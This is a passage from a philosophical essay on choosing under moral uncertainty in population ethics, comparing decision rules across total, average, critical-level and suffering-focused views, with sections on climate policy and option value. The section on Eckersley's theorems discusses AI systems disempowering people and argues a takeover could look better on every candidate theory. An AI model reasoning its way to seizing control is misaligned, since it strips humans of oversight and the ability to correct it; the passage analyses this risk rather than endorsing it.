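MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also suggest that two theories can be put on a common scale by assuming they agree about different things. If the total view and the threshold view agree about the value of terrible lives instead of lives at level 1, lives at level 1 have only infinitesimal value on the threshold view. Mixed is then as bad as 10¹² terrible lives on the threshold view, but on the total view it is as good as 9 × 10¹² terrible lives are bad. A credence of more than 10% in the total view would make Mixed better than Empty. They find this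 kind of scale less natural, but recommend giving it some credence. But the result then depends mainly on how someone divides their credence between the two scales, and it is hard to see what evidence could guide that division.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, prove that the problem is general. Given any set of theories and any credence, however small, one can add theories that together have no more than that credence but determine the whole ranking of options. They propose two rules that limit this effect.

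The first discards the most extreme values before averaging, up to a fixed share of credence at each end. The person with 94% credence in the average view, 5% in the total view and 1% in a critical level of 5 can serve as an example, assuming every theory gives Empty a value of 0. Discarding up to 10% at each end removes both the total view and the critical-level view, so the person follows the average view and chooses Empty.

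The second rule compares median values, with each theory weighted by credence. This prevents a minority of theories from determining the ranking just because their stakes are enormous. But as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge, any theory with more than half the credence determines the ranking, even if almost nothing is at stake on it. The median can also make an unlikely theory decisive. If the total view and a critical level of 5 each have 45% credence and the average view has 10%, the average view supplies the median value for Crowded, and the rule selects Empty because the average view ranks it slightly higher.

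### Rules that need no common scale

The simplest alternative is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argue in *In defence of my favourite theory* that this rule gives consistent choices over time without comparing values between theories. But *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* points out that if such comparisons are possible, the rule has a serious problem, because it follows a slightly more credible theory even when far more is at stake according to another.

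The rule's result also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the total view and 60% in critical-level views, spread evenly over levels 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If these count as six theories, each has 10%, so the total view is the favourite and the rule selects Crowded, although the person is 60% sure that Empty is better. If they count as one theory, the rule selects Empty.

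Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as one only if the person is certain that they will never face a case where the theories imply different choices. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that almost any difference between theories could matter in some case, so real people would have very little credence even in their favourite theory. Choosing the option most likely to be best avoids this problem but still ignores how much is at stake.

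A more elaborate alternative rescales every theory so that its values have the same variance, a measure of their spread across the options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend this only for theories that have no true common scale, as a fair way to give each an "equal say". With two options, equal variance makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so the option favoured by theories with more total credence wins. If credence is divided between the total and average views, Crowded then wins only if the view that favours it has more than 50% of the credence, compared with 0.09% before.

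With Good added to the options, Crowded ranks above Empty if credence in the total view exceeds about 11%. This is because, relative to the spread of all three futures, the difference between Empty and Crowded is large on the total view but small on the average view, where Good is far better than both. Someone with 30% credence in the total view would therefore rank Empty above Crowded when these are the only options, and Crowded above Empty when Good is also available. Calculating variance over all conceivable options would prevent this reversal, but nobody knows how to do the calculation.

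Gustafsson's later paper, *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a problem for all these rules. Over a series of choices, they can lead someone to do worse in expectation according to every theory in which that person has any credence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone reads a book defending the total view or one defending the average view. Either book will leave the reader with 51% credence in the theory it defends. The reader will then face a choice on which the two theories disagree. The option favoured by the book's theory will bring a gain of 1 according to that theory but a loss of 10 according to the other. Following the favourite theory, or equalising variance, therefore gives an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 10 according to each theory. Making the opposite choices gives an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 1, so both theories favour that policy. Reaching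 this conclusion doesn't require comparing the theories' units.

Bargaining uses such differences. In a moral parliament, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and they can trade support on one decision for support on another. Suppose that the total and average views have equal numbers of delegates and face two decisions, one between Empty and Crowded and the other between Good and Crowded. On the average view, the second decision matters about eight times as much as the first. On the total view, the first matters slightly more. Delegates on both sides would rather trade than toss a coin for each decision, so they would agree on Crowded over Empty and Good over Crowded. This again gives the ranking Good, Crowded, Empty, but without depending on a narrow range of critical levels.

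Bargaining works less well if Empty and Crowded are the only options and no other decision is available for trade. A standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get without agreement, with each gain raised to the power of its credence. Suppose that without agreement each theory gets its worst outcome, and that the parties may agree on a lottery with probability q of Crowded. With credence p in the total view, they maximise

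q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p)

and the maximum is at q = p. Rescaling either theory's values makes no difference. The result is a lottery that leads to extinction with probability 1 − p, which hardly anyone would regard as a sensible compromise.

The next table compares the rules on this choice. Expected moral value again uses the scale set in Empty.

| Credences | Expected moral value | Most credible theory | Equal variance | Nash bargaining |
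|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% total, 70% average | Crowded | Empty | Empty | 30% chance of Crowded |
| 75% total, 25% critical level 5 | Empty | Crowded | Crowded | 75% chance of Crowded |
| 40% total, 35% average, 25% critical level 5 | Empty | Crowded | Empty | 40% chance of Crowded |

Bargaining is more attractive when the options are divisible. The Happier Lives Institute describes a donor who has 40% credence in a theory that strongly favours giving to benefit future generations, and who must weigh it against a theory that favours global health charities. If the donor has 60% credence in the second theory, and each theory's gain is measured by the money its cause receives, Nash's solution gives 40% of the money to future generations. They would get nothing if the donor followed the most credible theory, and could get everything if the donor maximised expected moral value.

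Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes taking the numbers from how much one would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than from how much value the theory assigns to it. Someone who supposed that the total view were true might still not desire Crowded a thousand times as much as a population a thousandth of its size. That would keep the total view from dominating, but the choice would then depend partly on how strongly a person can care about huge numbers.

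### Incomplete and cyclic theories

Greaves and Ord exclude axiologies that leave some populations incomparable or rank some in a cycle, each better than the next. They call this a moderately large restriction in practice and say they have very little idea how to treat the general case.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest handling incomplete theories by filling in the missing comparisons in every coherent way, and counting an option as the better choice only if it has the higher expected value under every completion. For the critical-range view with levels from 0 to 5, the simplest application treats each level in the range as one completion. With credence r in this view and the rest in the total view, the effective critical level ranges from 0 to 5 × r. Crowded is therefore the better choice if r is below 20%. Above that, neither Crowded nor Empty is the better choice, even for someone with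 79% credence in the total view. If the rest of the credence is in a critical level of 5 instead, Empty is the better choice as long as credence in the critical-range view is below 80%.

A more radical theory can prevent a ranking even when someone gives it very little credence. In one of their examples, someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism but gives 0.01% credence to a theory on which nobody's welfare is comparable with anyone else's. This person could save a hundred lives or spare someone else a headache. One coherent way of completing the radical theory makes preventing the headache a trillion times as valuable as saving the lives, which outweighs utilitarianism even at 0.01% credence. Other completions favour saving the lives, so neither option is the better choice. MacAskill calls this infectious incomparability. Empty and Crowded would become incomparable in the same way for anyone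 with the slightest credence in a theory on which populations of different sizes are never comparable.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord limit the radical theory's influence by treating it as having no common scale with the other theories and giving each way of completing it the same variance as utilitarianism. A theory with 0.01% credence then can't block the choice to save a hundred lives. But this approach brings back the problems of equal variance, including rankings that change when another option becomes available.

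Even this method does not work for cyclic theories. Suppose a theory ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. No three numbers can represent this ranking, since each would have to be larger than the next and the last larger than the first. Someone who gives some credence to Temkin's or Rachels's suggestion that betterness is not transitive therefore has no numbers to enter for that theory in the formula for expected moral value.

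## The rankings on which axiologies agree

Expected moral value depends on credences and on a common scale, and a small change in either can reverse the choice between Empty and Crowded. Someone who trusts neither can fall back on the comparisons that every theory accepts. Take a list of theories, and let Vᵢ(x) be the value of future x on theory i. Then

x is at least as good as y if and only if Vᵢ(x) ≥ Vᵢ(y) for every theory i on the list

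If x has at least as high a value as y on every theory, and a higher value on at least one, x is better. If x has a higher value on some theories and y has a higher value on others, the rule leaves them unranked. The resulting partial order is transitive but may be incomplete. The rule needs no common scale because it never compares one theory's values with another's.

### Seven pairs out of fifteen

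The six model futures make 15 pairs, and the five axiologies rank them as follows.

| Theory | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Total view | Crowded, Mixed, Good, Empty, Torment, Bleak |
| Critical level 5 | Good, Empty, Torment, Bleak, Crowded, Mixed |
| Average view | Good, Empty, Torment, Crowded, Mixed, Bleak |
| Negative utilitarianism and asymmetric person-affecting view | Good, Empty and Crowded tie, then Torment, Bleak, Mixed |

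The axiologies agree on how to rank seven pairs. Good is at least as good as Empty, Empty is better than Torment, and Torment is better than Bleak. By transitivity, Good is also better than Torment and Bleak, and Empty is better than Bleak. In the seventh pair, Crowded ranks above Mixed.

Each of the other eight pairs involves Crowded or Mixed. The total view ranks these two futures at the top and the critical-level view ranks them at the bottom, so those two theories disagree on all eight pairs. A critical-range view with levels from 0 to 5 therefore ranks exactly the same seven pairs. Without the total view, the theories would agree on 12 pairs instead of seven. Leaving out any other single theory would add at most one more.

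Good over Empty is the least secure of the seven, because the two futures tie on negative utilitarianism and the asymmetric view. Whether Good counts as better depends on whether every theory has to rank it higher or it is enough that none ranks it lower. The stricter rule leaves Good and Empty unranked, so only six pairs remain. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, show that the same choice matters for views with a range of critical levels. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 5 inclusive and someone adds a life at exactly 5. The addition is an improvement at every critical level below 5 and makes no difference at 5. The larger population is therefore better on the more lenient rule, while the two populations are incomparable on the stricter one. Many writers had assumed that the two rules were equivalent, and Bossert's earlier work with two co-authors switched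 between them.

### How easily the agreement shrinks

Adding a theory to the list can remove agreements but never create them. Lexical Totalism counts severe suffering as worse than any amount of mild suffering, so it ranks Torment below Bleak, and the theories no longer agree on that pair. Changing the futures can also remove agreements.

| Change | Pairs lost or gained | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
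| Every theory must rank the better future strictly higher | Loses Good over Empty | 6 |
| Add Lexical Totalism | Loses Torment over Bleak | 6 |
| The Common past averages −5 instead of 10 | Loses Empty over Bleak and Torment over Bleak | 5 |
| 1% of the new people in Good live at −100 | Loses Good over Empty and Good over Torment | 5 |
| Remove the total view | Gains five pairs | 12 |

If the Common past averaged −5, perhaps because it included wild animals, Bleak would raise the average to about −1.04, and the average view would rank Bleak above Empty. The change to Good matters more in practice, because any large population will probably include some terrible lives. The flawed version of Good contains ten billion such lives, ten times as many as Torment, so negative utilitarianism and the asymmetric view rank it below Torment and Empty.

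If we make the first four changes together, three pairs remain: the flawed version of Good over Bleak, Empty over Torment, and Crowded over Mixed. Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism would remove the flawed version of Good over Bleak if it also counted one terrible life as worse than any amount of mild suffering. In the last two pairs, the worse future contains everyone in the better one plus some people whose lives are terrible. On nearly every theory, adding such people and changing nothing else makes things worse, but the average view is an exception if the existing average is below −100.

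The rule's rankings also depend on which theories are included. A theory with 1% credence can block a comparison as effectively as one with 90%, and a theory on which suffering is good would block nearly all comparisons. Excluding theories that seem too unlikely could solve this, but it requires judging how likely they are, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

### Order and priority

The theories may agree about which future is better but disagree about which improvement to work on. People can't choose a future outright, but they may be able to move a little probability from one to another. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) studies a natural extension of the agreement rule to such cases. One gamble is at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high on every theory. The table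 shows how much expected value each theory assigns to moving 1% of probability.

| Theory | From Empty to Good | From Torment to Empty | From Bleak to Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 8 × 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| Critical level 5 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.05 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Average view | 0.64 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| Negative utilitarianism and asymmetric person-affecting view | 0 | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |

None of these changes is a loss on any of the theories. But on the total view, moving 1% of probability from Empty to Good is worth 800 times as much as moving 1% from Torment to Empty, so work against Torment would be better on every theory only if the same money could move more than 800 times as much probability. On negative utilitarianism, moving probability from Empty to Good is worth nothing, so preventing extinction would never be better on every theory, however much easier it became.

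The choice between preventing Torment and preventing Bleak is easier, but the theories don't always agree on it either. Moving a given amount of probability from Bleak to Empty is worth 10 times as much as moving it from Torment to Empty on the average view, 100 times as much on the total view, and about 571 times as much with a critical level of 5. Every theory would therefore favour spending money on preventing Bleak if the same money could reduce the probability of Torment by less than 10 times as much, and on preventing Torment if it could reduce that probability by more than about 571 times as much. Between those figures, the rule doesn't settle the choice, even though all five theories agree that Bleak is worse.

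### An objection to incomplete rankings

Lederman and colleagues raise a problem for incomplete rankings that appears only when chance is involved. Suppose a fair coin determines who exists, and everyone who exists has welfare level 3. In one gamble, heads produces Amy, Bo and Cal, and tails produces Amy alone. In another, heads produces Amy and Bo, and tails produces Amy and Cal. Each person has the same chance of existing, and the same welfare if they exist, in both gambles, so the gambles seem equally good. If Amy's welfare in the first gamble rises to 3.1, that gamble should be better.

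The agreement rule ranks the improved gamble above the other. Its expected value is 6.1 against 6 on the total view, and −3.9 against −4 on the critical-level view with a critical level of 5. The average view also favours it, and the remaining two theories treat the gambles as tied. But the rule can't rank either outcome of one gamble against either outcome of the other, because at welfare level 3 the total view favours more people and the critical-level view favours fewer.

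This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is at least as good as some outcome of the second. Lederman and colleagues prove that, given some further assumptions, anyone who accepts Negative Dominance must use a complete ranking with a single critical level.

The argument is a serious problem for people who think that goodness itself is incomplete, but it has less force against a rule that only records where theories agree. The theories disagree about how to rank the outcomes because the outcomes differ in population size. They can still consistently agree about the gambles, because both gambles produce two people on average, so the differences in size cancel out and only Amy's small gain remains.

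### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

Most AI systems pursue an objective function, which ranks all outcomes by giving each a score. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as autonomous weapons and software that allocates medical care, should not have one. Any complete ranking of populations will violate some condition that people care about. Learning from human feedback doesn't solve the problem if the system still learns a complete ranking. Eckersley also thinks it would be irresponsible to design a system to reject one particular condition while there is so little agreement about which to reject.

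He suggests that such systems should instead have a partial order or an uncertain ordering, which assigns a probability to each claim that one outcome is better than another. He shows that in both cases an impossibility theorem becomes a theorem about the least uncertainty a system can have.

Arrhenius's circle of five populations shows why a system with a partial order must leave at least two comparisons open. If the system's ranking includes the first four comparisons, then by transitivity it must also rank 101 million people at level 2 at least as high as 101 million at level 3. This settles the fifth comparison wrongly, so the system can't leave only that one open. The same is true of any other single comparison in the circle.

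The total view and the critical-level view with a critical level of 5 disagree on exactly two comparisons. The first is whether adding 100 million lives at level 1 is at least as good as adding 1,000 terrible lives. The second is whether 900,000 excellent lives and 101,000 lives at level 3 are at least as good as 101 million lives at level 3. Including negative utilitarianism creates a third disagreement, because on that theory benefits to well-off people can't make up for the terrible lives.

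Eckersley states the theorem for conditions and assumes that each condition supports one comparison. That assumption doesn't hold for Arrhenius's five conditions, because General Non-Extreme Priority supports both the third and fourth comparisons in the circle. Someone who doubted only that condition could therefore leave two comparisons open.

A bound on credences is easier to derive and doesn't need a circle. If five conditions can't all be true, at least one is false however things turn out. The probabilities that each is false must therefore add up to at least 1. Writing p₁ to p₅ for the credences in the five conditions,

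(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + (1 − p₄) + (1 − p₅) ≥ 1

and so

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ ≤ 4

The credences in the five conditions average at most 80%, so they can't all be above 80%. With n conditions, the limit is (n − 1)/n. Eckersley proves a corresponding result for comparisons, that in a circle of n steps, every uncertain ordering has at least one step where the probability of error is 1/n or more.

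Arrhenius's proof also assumes that betterness is transitive and that small steps connect all welfare levels. If these assumptions are also open to doubt, there are seven claims that can't all be true, and the limit rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

A person can satisfy the bound and still have little doubt about which futures are better. A committed supporter of the total view could have 4% credence in Weak Quality Addition and 99% in each of the other four conditions. These credences add up to exactly 4, and this person would have hardly any doubt that Crowded is better than Good. The theorem rules out confidence in all five conditions, but doubt makes little difference to choices unless it is spread among several of them.

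### Choosing with a partial order

A system that can't rank its options could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equally good, or do research to settle the ranking. Eckersley lists these possibilities and concedes that none is ideal.

Doing nothing also amounts to choosing Empty if it would lead to extinction. Asking a human supervisor is sensible when the supervisor knows something that the system doesn't. But the supervisor faces the same conflict between theories, and when answering one question at a time, can easily approve a series of changes that they would reject as a whole.

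Treating unranked options as equally good can lead a system to choose a future that every theory ranks below another it could have had. Suppose a system plans to bring about Crowded but can switch its plan to Empty, and later from Empty to Mixed. Neither pair is ranked, so it could make both switches and end up with Mixed, which all five theories rank below Crowded. It could avoid this by refusing any option that every theory ranks below one it has already turned down. Its choice between Empty and Mixed would then depend on whether Crowded had once been available, which seems irrelevant to how good either future is.

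A more permissive rule, called maximality, is meant for people who can't settle on a single set of probabilities. They may choose any option unless another has higher expected value on every set they find plausible. Mogensen (2019) examines this rule in *Maximal cluelessness* and concludes that no compelling decision theory both reflects how uncertain we are about long-run effects and supports the priorities that effective altruists usually favour. When the uncertainty is about theories, maximality similarly permits someone to work on preventing either extinction or Torment, because each is the better choice on some theory. Maximality may correctly describe what reason requires, but it gives a funder very little help in choosing between the two.

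An uncertain ordering makes more decisions possible. Eckersley suggests that a system could take the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the next action's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. It could also choose at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best, so that it wouldn't always sacrifice the same values. But both rules ignore how much is at stake.

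Eckersley also hopes that uncertain objectives would make AI systems less dangerous. A system with almost any fixed goal may have reason to disempower people who might get in its way. He conjectures that powerful systems whose objectives are certain and open-ended will nearly always do this, and that systems with uncertain objectives will do it only if other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

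These are conjectures, and the exception may cover the cases that matter most. Control over resources is useful for almost any goal, so taking power could have higher expected value on every theory a system considers. If the system expected people to bring about Bleak and itself to bring about Good, a takeover would be better on all five axiologies. Doubt about what is good may make someone more tolerant, but it doesn't have to when the same intolerant action would serve all the candidate goals.

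### Whether climate policy depends on population ethics

Theories that disagree about many possible futures might still agree about the available policies. Climate change is a useful test, because it will affect how many people live as well as how well they live. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrote that the choice between promoting total and average wellbeing "will make a great difference to the conclusions we reach". Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, argue that the choice may not make a great difference.

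Their example is a choice of how far to cut emissions, from 0% to 100%. A 90% cut might be only slightly worse than a complete one on the average view, and much worse on the total view. But if deeper cuts are always better on both views, a complete cut is best on both. Economists call this a corner solution, because the best choice is at the edge of what is possible.

A more realistic example is investment in girls' education and women's status in poor countries. Suppose it improves the lives of the women and those around them, and leads some of them to have fewer children. Suppose it also reduces climate damage so much that the expected gain in good lives in later centuries exceeds the number lost in this one. Total and average welfare would both rise, so the total and average views would both favour the investment. Arrhenius and colleagues assume these effects for the sake of argument,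 and say only that the agreement might well happen.

Two of the same authors also worked on a paper in which the theories disagree. *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) used a standard economic model to calculate the best carbon price under two United Nations population projections. On the total view, the best price for 2025 was 85% higher with the high projection than with the low one. On a version of the average view that adds up each period's average wellbeing, it was only 5% higher. Whether slower population growth would be an improvement overall also depended on the theory. The two papers are compatible, since theories can agree that emissions should eventually fall to zero while disagreeing about how much to spend on cutting them this decade.

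Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017) address extinction more directly in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*. Their model starts with a 0.1% annual risk that humanity dies out and adds risk for each degree of warming above 1°C. They compare unchecked emissions with policies to limit warming to 3°C or 2°C, using a range of theories from the average view to the total view.

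| Extra annual extinction risk per degree | Policy favoured by the average view | Policy favoured by the total view |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3°C | 3°C |
| one in a million | 3°C | 2°C |
| one in 100,000 or more | 2°C | 2°C |

These results are for one moderate level of aversion to inequality. The choice of theory matters when warming adds a very small risk and stops mattering once the risk is large enough.

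This is evidence that theories can agree about preventing extinction, but the agreement depends on the model's assumption that later generations are richer, which means a longer future raises average welfare as well as the total. If humanity were heading for Crowded, a longer future would lower the average, and the total and average views would disagree. The model also leaves out theories that focus on suffering. Under negative utilitarianism, preventing extinction would be a loss if it led to the flawed version of Good.

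Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that ordinary economic growth and human development might make war and pandemics less likely, and so do as much for humanity's survival as projects such as deflecting asteroids. The total and average views could then both support growth, and we wouldn't have to settle how bad extinction is. But growth also pays for new technology, and if advanced AI is one of the main dangers, faster progress might increase the risk.

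The paper also mentions that a ranking doesn't show how much worse one option is than another, a limit that applies well beyond climate policy. A politician with little influence may have to accept a 95% cut in emissions instead of 100% to make progress on health care. Knowing that 100% is best doesn't help them decide whether that trade is worthwhile. Someone dividing a budget between several catastrophes faces the same problem.

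They also propose restricting the conditions of population ethics to populations of realistic size. The Repugnant Conclusion places no upper limit on population size, so a theory could avoid it by departing from the total view only for populations too large ever to exist. Arrhenius and colleagues doubt that this removes what people find repugnant. By one estimate, the universe's energy could support 10⁵⁸ simulated lives. If an excellent life is 100 times as good as one barely worth living, the total view would still rank some population of lives barely worth living within that limit above 10⁵⁶ excellent ones. In the model, lives at level 1 could outweigh Good unless the limit were 8 × 10¹³ new people or fewer, and Crowded has more than 12 times that many.

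### Keeping options open

Theories might also agree that it is better to postpone the decision about whether humanity should continue. Extinction is permanent, but people who survive can learn more about ethics. If they conclude that the future will be bad, they can decide not to settle other planets or even to stop having children. Someone unsure whether humanity's future is good could therefore support survival now and leave the judgment to wiser descendants.

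The main objection, made in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, is that the people in charge of a terrible future would be unlikely to reflect carefully and then agree to end it. If they were willing and able to, their world would probably not have become so terrible. The post quotes a similar argument from Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, including misaligned AI. Such rulers would make worse decisions about space settlement than people would today.

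Suppose, for illustration, that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance that thoughtful people will be in charge and a 10% chance that indifferent rulers will be. If nobody later changes course, the chance of Bleak is 1% under the thoughtful people and 50% under the indifferent rulers, so the overall chance is 0.9% + 5% = 5.9%. If the thoughtful people always notice the danger and stop in time, the overall chance falls only to 5%, so the option to stop removes less than a sixth of the risk.

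The option may also be temporary. The post also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who points out that once civilisations have spread across space, the distances between them could make it very hard to coordinate on reducing suffering. Survival also keeps bad options open along with good ones, because it creates the possibility of losing control later.

Lukas Gloor, another writer quoted in the post, still gives the argument some weight. Later generations will know more about the world, and even a thoughtful society might have some suffering left to prevent. He thinks these considerations make extinction risk a good deal more important for someone who focuses on suffering, but not a top priority for someone with only a small credence in theories that give great weight to happiness. The argument becomes much more relevant as that credence grows.

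Even thoughtful descendants might not use their options in a way that every theory would welcome. One commenter on the post observed that the argument works best when the options kept open are one's own. Other people might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or value retribution. Suppose a future society will reflect for a long time, come to accept the total view, and therefore choose Crowded over Empty. A supporter of the average view has a reason to welcome leaving the choice to that society only if they expect its reflection to lead people to the truth and think the total view might be true.

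The argument supports preventing permanent dictatorship as well as extinction, because a regime that nobody can overthrow also takes away later choices. Another commenter thought that avoiding such permanent outcomes would be good whether or not the future was good on the whole. The post's author replied that a bad permanent outcome might prevent something worse. For example, all five axiologies would favour a permanent regime that produced Crowded if the only alternative was Mixed.
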